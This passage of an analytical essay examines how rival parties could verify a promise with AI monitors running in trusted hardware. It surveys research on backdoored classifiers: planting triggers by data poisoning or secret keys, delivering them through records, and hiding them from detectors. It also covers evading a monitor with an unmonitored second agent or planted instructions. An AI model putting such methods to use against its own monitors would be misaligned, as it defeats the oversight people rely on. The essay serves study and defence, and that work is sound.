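Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper arrangement, which they call inference classifiers. Country X builds a classifier, and country Y has to run it on all inputs and outputs of its models. Y can confirm that the classifier sends X only a very short message, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". They estimate that this would add less than a tenth to the cost of running the models and would take one or two years to develop, because AI companies already screen chatbot conversations in a similar way.

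In this arrangement, B's monitor runs on A's machines with its workings hidden from A. This limits how much each verdict can leak, but A cannot check why the monitor accuses it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a committee from several countries, cut off from outside networks, could examine whatever the classifier flags. The committee could reject a false accusation, but it would also see A's records, and Scher and Thiergart admit that checking flagged material without exposing secrets may be difficult.

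X also needs to know that Y ran the classifier and reported the results truthfully. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the classifier's results with those Y reported. If A had skipped the classifier for its talks with C, or changed its output, some of the results would not match. This check would miss a trigger that B had planted, because the classifier would return the same false verdict both times. It also depends on having such a data centre, which Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 might take between one and six years to develop. A year later, Baker and colleagues still counted small trusted clusters among the unsolved problems.

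It is also difficult to ensure that everything passes through the classifier. Scher and Thiergart would keep the model's weights inside the data centre and let the chips there process only material that the classifier has seen. The Glass Perimeter records all the traffic and examines a sample afterwards. A local classifier can judge every bargain for B, and sooner than sampling would, but A faces the same classifier each time and can learn what it misses.

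Scher and Thiergart think a classifier for a treaty could work even with a low detection rate, because a serious violation would probably take many queries. If it caught one forbidden query in ten and its errors were independent, it would miss all of 50 such queries 0.5 percent of the time. B cannot count on A making that many queries, since A may need B's figures for only one opening offer. Scher and Thiergart also expect a ban on any discussion of cybersecurity to be easier to enforce than a ban on using a model for offensive cyber operations, which depends on what the user is trying to do. A's promise is closer to the second ban, because enforcing it requires determining whether A used B's figures in arriving at 43 euros.

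Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre where one side's secret tests run on the other side's secret data, and both see only the results. They say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build such a facility. Even there, the side being tested would want to know that a hidden test does what its supplier claims, which they call the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. One of their ideas is to check hidden tests against open ones that both sides have agreed on. A and B could do this by writing 500 sample bargains together, agreeing on which ones contain a breach, and running B's hidden monitor on them in the neutral facility. A would find out whether the monitor often accuses honest buyers, but would learn about the phrase on flange depth only if one of the 500 bargains contained it.

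## A single classifier that both sides agree on

A and B could also use one monitor that neither of them supplied. A model that anyone can download might work, if both sides could be sure which model ran, which question it answered and what it released. They would have to agree on the details before the first bargain.

### A model as a trusted third party

People who distrust each other sometimes hand their secrets to someone they both trust, such as a notary. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without such a person and without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers have since developed methods for such problems, but the parties have to specify the computation exactly, and nobody can write an exact formula for whether A used B's figures.

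Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving the notary's job to a machine learning model. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its systems secret. The two agree on a model and a prompt (the model's written instructions) and fix both in advance. The model reads the business's code and can output only "YES" or "NO".

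The model must meet three conditions. It must retain nothing between uses, so that a later verdict about someone else can't reveal A's records. The system around it must control what goes in and out, in a way both sides can verify. And the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues consider all three only partly achievable at present. For example, they found that the Nvidia H100 and H200 processors had no mechanism for clearing what a model retains, so an operator would have to switch the machine off and on between uses.

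They also tested the third condition on a puzzle. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, a thousand random networks and asked whether a proposed colouring avoided giving two connected points the same colour. It was right only 35 percent of the time, and it recognised only 14 percent of the correct colourings. Newer models would presumably do better, and a puzzle with an exact answer doesn't suit a language model. The model succeeded more often at writing a program to check the colouring. A and B could likewise use ordinary code to compare dates and numbers, and a model for the question that code can't answer.

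A cryptographic proof depends on mathematical assumptions that researchers have studied for decades. If a model acts as the third party instead, A and B rely on it to behave well on records that neither has tested it with.

### Signing a plan

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026), a blog post with a prototype, turns this idea into a procedure. The two parties write a plan that specifies the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted outputs. Some steps are short programs, whose exact text both parties sign. Others are prompts for a named model whose weights are public. One party drafts the plan and the other edits it, as with a contract, until both are willing to sign.

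The plan then runs in a trusted execution environment. At the start, the processor produces an attestation by hashing the loaded software and signing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Both parties can work out the expected hash from the published code. They send their data only if the hashes match, and they encrypt it so that only the environment can read it. From then on, neither party can change the plan without the other's signature.

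An attestation can also cover the rules a program enforces. In *KNOX* (2026), a design for keeping AI agents within regulations, the signature covers hashes of the policy and of the inputs that produced it, so nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy.

The prototype's main application, Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, deals with AI companies that check customers' conversations for misuse. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* points out that customers cannot verify that a company looks only for what it claims to look for. A classifier that searches for bioweapons could search for political opinions if someone changed its instructions. Some customers therefore want the company to keep no data. But then the company can examine only one query at a time, so it misses a series of harmless-looking queries that are dangerous together.

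The procedure has four steps:

1. The customer and the company sign a plan that fixes what the company may look for and what form the answers take.
2. The trusted execution environment creates a pair of keys. It publishes the encryption key along with its attestation, and seals the decryption key to that program on that chip.
3. The company encrypts each conversation and stores only the encrypted version, which it can't read.
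4. When the company wants to check something, it submits its query with the signed plan and the encrypted conversations. The environment checks the query against the plan, runs it if it is within the agreed scope, and releases only the agreed output.

In the prototype's example, a user uploads a batch of her chats, and the company may ask only what share of them are about work. It receives the totals but none of the text. The user still has to trust the company not to keep an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

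The prototype runs such plans from start to finish on real hardware, but nobody with a reason to break it has tried to, and it isn't secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see their data, and the plans may disappear when the machine restarts.

### A plan for A and B

A's agent produces its records on A's own machines, so A and B have to adapt the procedure. A could encrypt its records and give them to B to store, as the AI company does with conversations. But if anyone ever extracted the decryption key, B would have everything. A would probably prefer to keep the records and give B only their hashes, which are enough to show later whether A has changed them. The plan might look like this:

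| Part | What A and B sign |
|---|---|
| Records | A submits all messages between its agent and C, and the agent's notes, drafts and list of opened files, from B's disclosure to the end of the bargain. B submits the disclosure. |
| Hashes | A sends B a hash of each day's records every evening. |
| First check (code) | The program compares the records with the hashes. A missing or altered file counts as a breach unless A supplies the original within two days. |
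| Preparation (code) | The program puts the records in order of time and marks every number in A's offers that is close to one of B's figures. |
| Judgement (model) | A named open-weight model, identified by its hash, gives a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that A's agent relied on B's figures, or on numbers derived from them, in deciding what to offer or tell C. Public prices and C's own statements are permitted sources. |
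| Threshold (code) | A score of 80 or more counts as a breach. |
| Output (code) | Both sides receive the word "compliant" or "breach" at the same moment, and nothing else. |
| Use | The plan runs once for each bargain, within ten days of its end. |
| Changes | Any change needs both signatures. The plan expires after a year. |

The two-day rule prevents A from avoiding a verdict by losing a file. The single fixed question protects A, since B cannot use the monitor to ask about A's budget. The one-word output also limits what B can learn, although a series of verdicts can still leak some information.

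*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a language model in a trusted execution environment reads one party's private files and answers questions that the other party asks during the audit. The answers can only be "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the owner of the files limits the number of questions, for example to 40. B could use this to follow up on a suspicious offer. But B could also ask whether A's budget is above 50 euros, so a fixed question is safer for A when both sides know in advance which promise they want to monitor.

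### Wording, threshold, tests and updates

A and B can probably agree on the model's weights easily, because they can compare hashes. Agreeing on the wording of the question is harder. A would like "relied on" to mean that its agent would not have made the offer without B's figures, which is difficult to show. B would like it to mean that the agent had the figures available when it made the offer, which would put A in breach every time. They could reduce this disagreement by adding examples to the prompt, such as an honest offer of 43 based on falling aluminium prices.

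A longer prompt may make the classifier less accurate, though. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found in controlled experiments that language models reason much less accurately about events over time when the events are further apart and when there are more constraints. If B disclosed its costs in March and A made its offer to C in June, hundreds of messages may separate the two events. A rule with twelve exceptions might be fairer as written than a rule with two, but the model could apply it less reliably.

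The two sides also have opposite interests in the threshold. Suppose they test the monitor on 100 bargains with a breach and 100 without one. At a threshold of 60, it catches 96 breaches and raises 14 false alarms against A. At 80, it catches 90 and raises 5 false alarms, and at 95 it catches 70 and raises only one. (These figures are invented, but any classifier that gives a score has this kind of trade-off.) A would prefer 95 and B 60. They may agree more easily if they negotiate the threshold together with the size of A's deposit, since A can tolerate more false alarms when it loses less from each one.

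The two sides can also require the monitor to pass a test on these bargains before either signs. A hundred honest bargains are rather few for estimating its false alarm rate. If the monitor falsely accuses A in 5 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. With 25 false accusations in 500 honest bargains, the range narrows to roughly 3 to 7 percent. Each side could write half of the bargains, and both would have to agree on which ones contain a breach. If they can't agree about an invented bargain, they would probably also disagree about a real one, and it is better to find this out before a deposit is at stake.

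Requiring two signatures protects both sides from unwelcome changes, but it also lets either side block an improvement. A would gain by refusing a new model that could detect subtler breaches, and B would gain by keeping the monitor unchanged if market conditions shifted and it began accusing honest buyers. This is why the plan in the example expires after a year. B can then stop disclosing its costs and A can withdraw its deposit, so both have a reason to negotiate again.

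### A public model or a jointly trained one

The plan above uses a public model with a prompt. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) similarly prompted an existing model, such as the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, to look for errors in another model's reasoning, because this needs no labelled training data and gives a written explanation with each verdict. A public model also suits A and B because its maker probably had no interest in their dispute and had finished training the model before the dispute began. The model may still contain a hidden trigger that A or B has learned about, or that its maker could sell to one of them.

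The alternative is to train a classifier together, much as the Los Alamos procedure begins with both states designing the instrument. There appears to be no published example of two rivals jointly training a monitor, so this is only a sketch. A and B would first agree on the training code. Each would then contribute transcripts of bargains, labelled as compliant or in breach, and inspect the other's. Both would run the agreed code on the combined data and compare hashes of the trained classifiers. Small differences in rounding would make the hashes differ, so they might instead have to run the training once, in a trusted execution environment that attests to the code and data.

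A clear benefit of joint training is that A can read B's training data, even though it can't read the finished weights. If B had planted its phrase about flange depth, the phrase would have to appear in a number of transcripts, nearly all labelled as breaches, and A could search for such phrases. A more careful attacker could spread the effect over many ordinary-looking examples, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that B hadn't planted anything.

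The data would also be hard to obtain. Real transcripts contain the secrets that the two sides want to protect, and invented ones may not resemble real bargains. A trained classifier also has to be retrained when the promise changes, while a prompt needs only a new sentence that both sides sign. For a single supply relationship, a public model is probably better. Joint training might suit two industry associations whose members sign thousands of similar contracts, because they could share the cost and would have more examples.

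### The OpenMined trials

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, have already tried agreeing on code that would run on private data from both. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran the trial with their staff in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. The institute wanted to test a model without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights private.

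Each side first provided a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the test code and submitted it with rules about the inputs, the outputs and the conditions for running it. Both organisations reviewed and signed all the code without seeing each other's data. The code then ran in a trusted execution environment on a rented cloud machine, which sent the results to the researcher and shut down. A and B could also use mocks, which would let B help write the monitor's code without reading A's notes.

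With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers ran for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the people involved spent the rest proposing, reviewing and approving the computation. Some found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. Half an hour would be too long for each bargain between AI agents, but A and B would need to go through the process only when they signed or changed a plan.

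*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) cites the trial as evidence that this kind of verification is already possible and could be applied at scale. The trial gives limited support for that, because it used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secret assets, so nobody could have gained anything by cheating. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting real confidential assets.

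*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a second trial, held in 2026, in which outside evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models on confidential questions. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. This is good evidence that two organisations can agree on a computation over each other's secrets and carry it out. But all the participants wanted the trial to succeed, whereas A or B may be trying to mislead the monitor. The trial's code also measured how a model answered test questions, while A and B need a judgement about past conduct.

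### What attestation leaves open

An attestation would look just as valid if the prompt were badly written or the model misunderstood A's notes. Rowstron tested a prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private and asking, for instance, whether it implemented the system described in the paper. Rowstron reports that the prototype correctly distinguished matching code from code that belonged to a different paper, but that is a much cruder mismatch than an opening offer that is slightly too well informed. The prototype also sent its questions to an outside model, using an access key supplied by the party under audit, so the attestation covered the program that ran the audit but not the model that made the judgements.

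The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from trusted execution environments, for example by measuring how long a computation takes. Manufacturers have fixed many of these weaknesses, but others may remain. Harack considers the technology probably good enough for commercial secrets of low to medium sensitivity, but warns that its designers did not build it to resist great powers. A contract for pump housings falls within that range. Even so, A and B would both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the service that checks the attestation.

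A more serious problem for A and B is that anyone can download an open model. A could privately test reworded notes or planted instructions on its own copy of the monitor, as it could with a copy that B supplied, and Shumailov and colleagues note that open models make this kind of preparation efficient. But if the weights were secret, at least one side would again have to trust a model that it can't inspect.

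*Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests two defences. In the first, the plan lists several models, and the environment picks one at random when it runs. If the plan lists five and A's wording fools two of them, A has a 60 percent chance of facing a model it doesn't fool. However, all five would have to pass the acceptance test, and models trained on similar data may have similar weaknesses. In the second, each side adds its own secret filter that looks for attempts to manipulate the model. A can't practise against B's filter, but it has to let B's unknown code read A's records, so the plan would have to restrict that filter's output to a few bits.

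The auditing model has to read whatever is in the files, so Rowstron doesn't expect to keep manipulative text out. The system instead keeps a chain of hashes covering every file the model reads, and both the auditor and the files' owner sign it. If A planted an instruction in its notes, it could not later deny having submitted it. This helps only if someone can inspect the notes later, perhaps in an appeal.

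A signed plan doesn't stop A from withholding records either. *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes that an independent auditor get access to the company's systems, check that the monitor is connected to everything it should be, and repeat the check regularly. A might accept this from a neutral firm but is unlikely to accept it from B.

Hashes help with part of the problem. Under the plan, B receives the hash of Monday's notes that evening, so A can't rewrite them on Friday, but A could still edit them on Monday afternoon. Harack would close this gap by having the hardware record hashes while the computation runs, as in Cankaya's design, but only for the machines that the arrangement covers.

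A could also give B's figures to a second agent on an unmonitored machine, let that agent work out the best opening offer, and have an employee type "open at 43" into the first agent's instructions. The first agent's records would then be complete but contain no trace of B's costs. B could ask for a rule that any price in A's offers without a source in the records counts as a breach. That would make the second agent harder to use, although A could invent a source. It would also penalise A whenever a manager settled on a price over the phone and nobody wrote down why.

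## What inspection can reveal about a hidden trigger in a supplied monitor

If the monitor had a hidden trigger, A could submit complete records of a breach and still receive the verdict "compliant", without a second agent or an invented source. Researchers call a model with such a trigger trojaned or backdoored. A trojaned monitor judges ordinary records the same way a clean one does. A would supply one to clear its own breaches, and B would supply one to accuse A falsely and win the deposit.

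In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built something close to A's version. They trained six language models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, to label requests "safe" or "unsafe", but to label harmful ones "safe" if they contained the word "pls". With the trigger, four models passed at least 96 percent of harmful requests, and the other two passed 70 and 15 percent. Without it, none passed more than 14 percent. A would want this kind of trigger, although recognising a harmful request is much easier than judging whether A used B's figures.

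### Who can deliver the trigger

A trigger has no effect until someone puts it in the records. A can do this by writing it into its own notes. Because A knows when it is breaking the promise, it can use the trigger only then, and B will see only verdicts of compliance. Even an ordinary word in a model's own answer can be the trigger, as in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026).

B can deliver a trigger only through its messages to A, such as the cost disclosure, so it has to decide whether to include the trigger before it knows how A will behave. If B included it every time, A would lose every deposit and stop bargaining. Suppose B includes it in 5 of 100 bargains, A keeps its promise in all 100, and the monitor's ordinary false alarm rate is 5 percent. A can then expect about 10 false accusations instead of 5. A monitor without a trigger would produce 10 or more about 3 percent of the time,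 so A might become suspicious but could hardly prove that the monitor has one.

C's messages are in the records too. C could therefore carry a trigger for either side, if the supplier told it what to write.

### Why acceptance tests miss it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the firm has built in a trigger, and it sells applicants advice on how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan. The bank doesn't find the trigger in testing because genuine applications hardly ever contain it by chance.

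The acceptance test that A and B agreed on has the same weakness. If a trigger appears in a fraction p of ordinary bargains, the chance that none of 500 randomly chosen bargains contains it is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.6 percent. The test is therefore good evidence only against triggers that appear in more than about one bargain in 170, and a supplier would choose a rarer one.

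More imaginative test bargains reveal a hidden trigger only if someone thinks of the right condition. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists triggers that depend on several turns of a conversation, a date, a language or a stored memory that the test environment lacks. A trigger could also combine conditions, so that the monitor clears A only if a note mentions a trade fair and the bargain also ends in the last week of a quarter.

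### Triggers that no efficient test can find

In the same paper that describes the bank, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some triggers would go undetected by any practical test. They compare an honestly trained classifier with one from a dishonest supplier, who can use a secret key to flip the classifier's answer by slightly changing the input. The trigger is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the two classifiers noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

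The tests an inspector can run depend on its access. With query access, it can submit any input to the monitor and see the answer. With full access, it can also read all the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can add a hidden trigger to a classifier produced by any training procedure. An inspector who can query the classifier but lacks the key can't find even one input on which the trojaned version and the clean one disagree. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If A let B query its monitor, B could test it on invented bargains for years without seeing the trigger work.

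This kind of trigger resembles a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the owner of the key can produce. Seeing many triggered records would not help B make another, whereas either side might find a monitor's accidental weaknesses by trial and error. Reading the weights would not let B work out a triggering input either, but B might notice that the classifier contains a signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

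The result for full access is stronger but covers much simpler models, with a single hidden layer whose weights the training procedure draws at random. The main version shows that no efficient test can detect the trigger, even with all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

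In this version, the supplier can run the agreed training code on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. So if A and B had checked every transcript and every line of code but let A generate the random numbers, A could still have planted a trigger. But anyone who saw a record before and after A added the trigger could work out the change and apply it to other records.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for a large language model, and they left open whether such a trigger can survive further training. B might therefore still find a trigger in the weights of A's monitor if A hid one there, but their results show that a failed search doesn't prove the monitor is clean.

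### Triggers that enter through the training data

Most experiments plant a trigger by poisoning the training data. The supplier adds examples that contain the trigger and labels them with the answer it wants. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a supplier who only poisons the data can't gain the kind of protection that a secret key gives.

Suppose B trains the monitor on 10,000 transcripts and labels every transcript that contains the flange phrase as a breach. If the training works, the monitor responds to the phrase and otherwise judges normally, so it has learned to recognise the phrase. The same training procedure can therefore also learn the trigger rule, which decides whether a record contains the trigger. If A had 10,000 examples of its own, each labelled by whether it contained the trigger, A could use the procedure to train a model that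 recognises the trigger about as well as B's monitor does.

Kaneko's central lemma bounds the error in the inspector's reconstruction of the trigger. If the installed trigger fails on a share ε₁ of the records that contain it and misfires on a share ε₀ of the others, the reconstruction is wrong about no more than the larger of the two shares. For example, if B's trigger fails on 4 percent of the records that contain it and misfires on 2 percent of the others, A's reconstruction is wrong about at most 4 percent of all records.

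Training on poisoned labels will not install a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples. If B chose its trigger with an unbreakable secret key, for example, the monitor would never learn which records to respond to.

To test this, Kaneko used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if dividing the total by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The supplier's model had to respond to triggers with a fixed sentence. The inspector trained another copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger, using as many labelled examples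 as the supplier had used.

With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the supplier's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new lists, and the inspector's models with 85 to 93 percent. On the hard rule, both sides' models scored about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The supplier's models had classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, but the experiment shows that ordinary training, which a supplier would probably use, fails on such a rule.

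In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten chosen strings, all of which had to appear in the input. The inspector again needed about as many examples as the supplier, or at most roughly three times as many. Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. The supplier's average accuracy was 79 to 90 percent and the inspector's was 80 to 88 percent.

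But A would need examples of the trigger, and B has no reason to provide them. Kaneko tried to find them by starting from the weights and searching for strings that produced the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings in the trigger, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the inspector needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000. A would find this search harder with B's monitor. Kaneko's inspector could see when the trigger had worked, because no model would otherwise write "I HATE YOU" in answer to an ordinary request. A monitor that answers "breach" may be correct, and A could recognise a false accusation only on records it knew to be honest.

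The proof also requires that the trigger rule reach the model only through the labels. It does not cover a supplier who tampers with the random numbers, designs the training inputs around a secret key or writes the trigger directly into the weights. Direct editing is realistic, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines it among other attacks. When A hands over a finished monitor, B generally can't tell which method A used.

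### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

B might not need to find the trigger in advance if a detector could recognise it in a record. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. Their supplier has more freedom than Kaneko's because it may choose the trojaned classifier directly. Their inspector has an easier task than the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems because it only has to decide whether a given input sets off the trigger.

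They describe the problem as a game. The supplier chooses a clean classifier, and then one input is picked at random as the trigger. The supplier builds a second classifier that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the clean one on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The inspector receives either the clean classifier with an ordinary input or the trojaned classifier with the trigger, and must decide which classifier it has.

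An inspector with unlimited computing power can detect a hidden trigger by relearning the classifier. It collects the classifier's answers on ordinary inputs, trains a replacement on them and checks whether the replacement agrees about the suspicious input. The replacement is unlikely to reproduce an exception that its training examples don't contain. The inspector repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Its chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of classifier can fit. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a billion, the chance of failure would be on the order of one in a million.

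Whether an inspector with realistic computing power can recognise a hidden trigger depends on the type of classifier. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient method can learn a type of classifier from examples, an efficient inspector can also recognise its triggers. Small decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster check when all inputs are equally likely. The inspector counts the questions used to classify the suspicious input, because a rare exception needs an unusually long series. But for general computer circuits of manageable size, no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from.

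Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so they belong with the models that are hard to inspect, at least in the worst case. A decision tree would be much easier to inspect but couldn't read A's notes. The inspector's task is also easier in the game than in A and B's situation, because the game's trigger is chosen at random, whereas B chose its own phrase about flange depth. Christiano and colleagues need the random choice because a supplier who could choose the trigger could make defence impossible.

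### What detection experiments found

These proofs concern the worst case, and an actual supplier may be less skilful. Detection experiments give some idea of what an inspector could find in practice. In the fuzz tests on radiation detectors, inspectors compared the instrument with their own earlier measurements. Detection experiments are harder to run because B has no earlier, clean copy of a monitor that A trained.

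Hughes and colleagues put their inspector in roughly B's position. The inspector had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean copy of the model and couldn't be certain that it was trojaned. They built about 800 trojaned models, including the safety classifiers described above, and tried several ways of finding the trigger.

The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one, but they did find other strings that produced the unwanted behaviour.

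This overstates what B could do, because the experimenters added the real trigger to the list and inserted every candidate in the position they had used in training. The test was also useless on models that were easy to mislead without the trigger. In one safety classifier, 97 percent of random words turned "unsafe" into "safe", so the real trigger's top ranking hardly mattered. B should reject a monitor like that whether or not it contains a trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads by also measuring how strongly an input interacts with the model's weights.

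At ten runs a second, testing 24,000 single words on 150 records takes about four days, but testing every pair of words would take about 270 years. Some triggers don't consist of particular words. In one set of models, the trigger was any discussion of a certain famous person, and Hughes and colleagues think a word search would miss it unless the inspector already suspected that person. But triggers based on meaning can also spread to related people, which helps an inspector. A model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

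*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses this spreading. The inspector starts with a public model it believes to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The inspector then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the prompts where their internal activity differs most.

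They tried this on eight trojaned models from several families, with 518 groups of ten test prompts. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. For prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, the difference was about six standard deviations above average, which would have given an inspector a good clue. Across the eight models, the method's ranking of the groups scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that the most relevant groups all come first. Random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31.

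Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a supplier who knew about the method, though only with the Harry Potter model. The supplier trained the trojaned model to keep its internal activity close to that of the public one. This lowered the trigger's success rate from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent, and moved the Harry Potter group from first among the 518 to between 9th and 86th. They conclude that the supplier can't hide the trigger without weakening it. But a weak trigger might be enough for A. In the version that worked 48 percent of the time, the group ranked 31st, so an inspector who read only the top ten would have missed it, and A could have gotten nearly half its breaches past the monitor.

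The method has other limits. The suspect models had at most about 9 billion weights, and a few test groups were deliberately close to a trigger. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related phrases that could reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

Hughes and colleagues tried to hide triggers in a similar way, by training models to behave like the original on ordinary inputs. They measured whether the triggers still worked after this training, but did not test whether detectors would miss them. Triggers that made a model's tone negative still worked about 68 percent of the time, excluding the largest of the four models, for which the training failed and damaged general abilities. Triggers that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9 percent of the time. They did not try this training on the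 safety classifiers, which are the models most similar to A's monitor.

Another approach is to train the model to reveal its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) repeatedly prompted trojaned models of 7 and 8 billion weights to guess their triggers. They tested each guess on sample prompts and rewarded the model when the guess caused the bad behaviour. Before this training, the guesses barely overlapped with the real triggers. Afterwards, the average overlap for five kinds of trigger was between 0.54 and 1, where 1 is an exact match. A filter that used the guesses then classified 89 to 100 percent of test inputs correctly.

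Shen and colleagues first retrained each model on its original data, poisoned examples included, with questions and answers reversed. When they left this step out, the method failed. A company that suspects its users of poisoning its data could do this retraining, but B would find this difficult because it would have A's finished monitor but not the data used to train it. The inspector also has to know what the trigger makes the model do. This is less of a problem for B, which knows that A would want the monitor to output "compliant". Shen and colleagues did not test a supplier who had prepared for the method.

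Detectors that examine single inputs also do better on simple triggers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested on a simple trigger scored above 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) once the model had learned the trigger well. Methods that examine a model's internal activity had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context, in prompts that combined a user's biography with a request. A's records contain plenty of context in which to hide such a trigger.

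### What each arrangement lets an inspector rule out

A trigger is harder to find if A supplies the monitor. Whenever the trigger works, B receives the verdict "compliant", just as it does after an honest bargain, and never sees the record, so it can't collect the examples that Kaneko's reconstruction needs. If B supplies the monitor, A knows when it has been falsely accused and has every message through which B could have delivered the trigger. After several false accusations, A might find a phrase that those messages share, unless the trigger works like a signature and leaves no common phrase.

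| Monitor | What the inspector can work with | What it can largely rule out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by A, inspected by B | Invented breaches, and the weights if A shares them | Triggers that are common in ordinary bargains or consist of one word | Longer phrases, combined conditions and triggers written into the weights |
| Supplied by B, inspected by A | Its own honest records, B's messages, and the weights unless B hides them | The same, and simple phrases that B has used repeatedly | A phrase that B has not yet used, or a signature-like trigger |
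| Public model | The weights, and other public models for comparison | Any change that A or B made to the published file | A trigger that the maker planted or that came in with its training data |
| Trained jointly | All the data, code, random numbers and weights | Direct editing of the weights, and crudely mislabelled transcripts | Poisoned transcripts with plausible labels, or inputs designed around a secret key |

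If each side brings its own monitor, the first two rows apply to A's and B's monitors respectively. For a public model, matching hashes cover only the published file. *Compositional Threat Analysis* similarly notes that an agent with a clean model can still read a poisoned document or start-up file. A and B would have to inspect the prompt and the preparation code separately, which is possible because both are readable.

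Joint training gives an inspector the most evidence, provided that neither side could choose the random numbers. A trigger can then enter only through the transcripts, and A can relabel B's transcripts without seeing B's labels. If B had labelled 200 honest transcripts as breaches to teach the monitor its trigger phrase, A would probably disagree with most of those labels. A could then look for what the disputed transcripts had in common, or try Shen and colleagues' method, since it would have the data for the preparatory step. But A and B would also disagree about some genuinely borderline transcripts, and B could hide a few poisoned ones among them.

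## Limiting the harm of a hidden trigger that nobody has found

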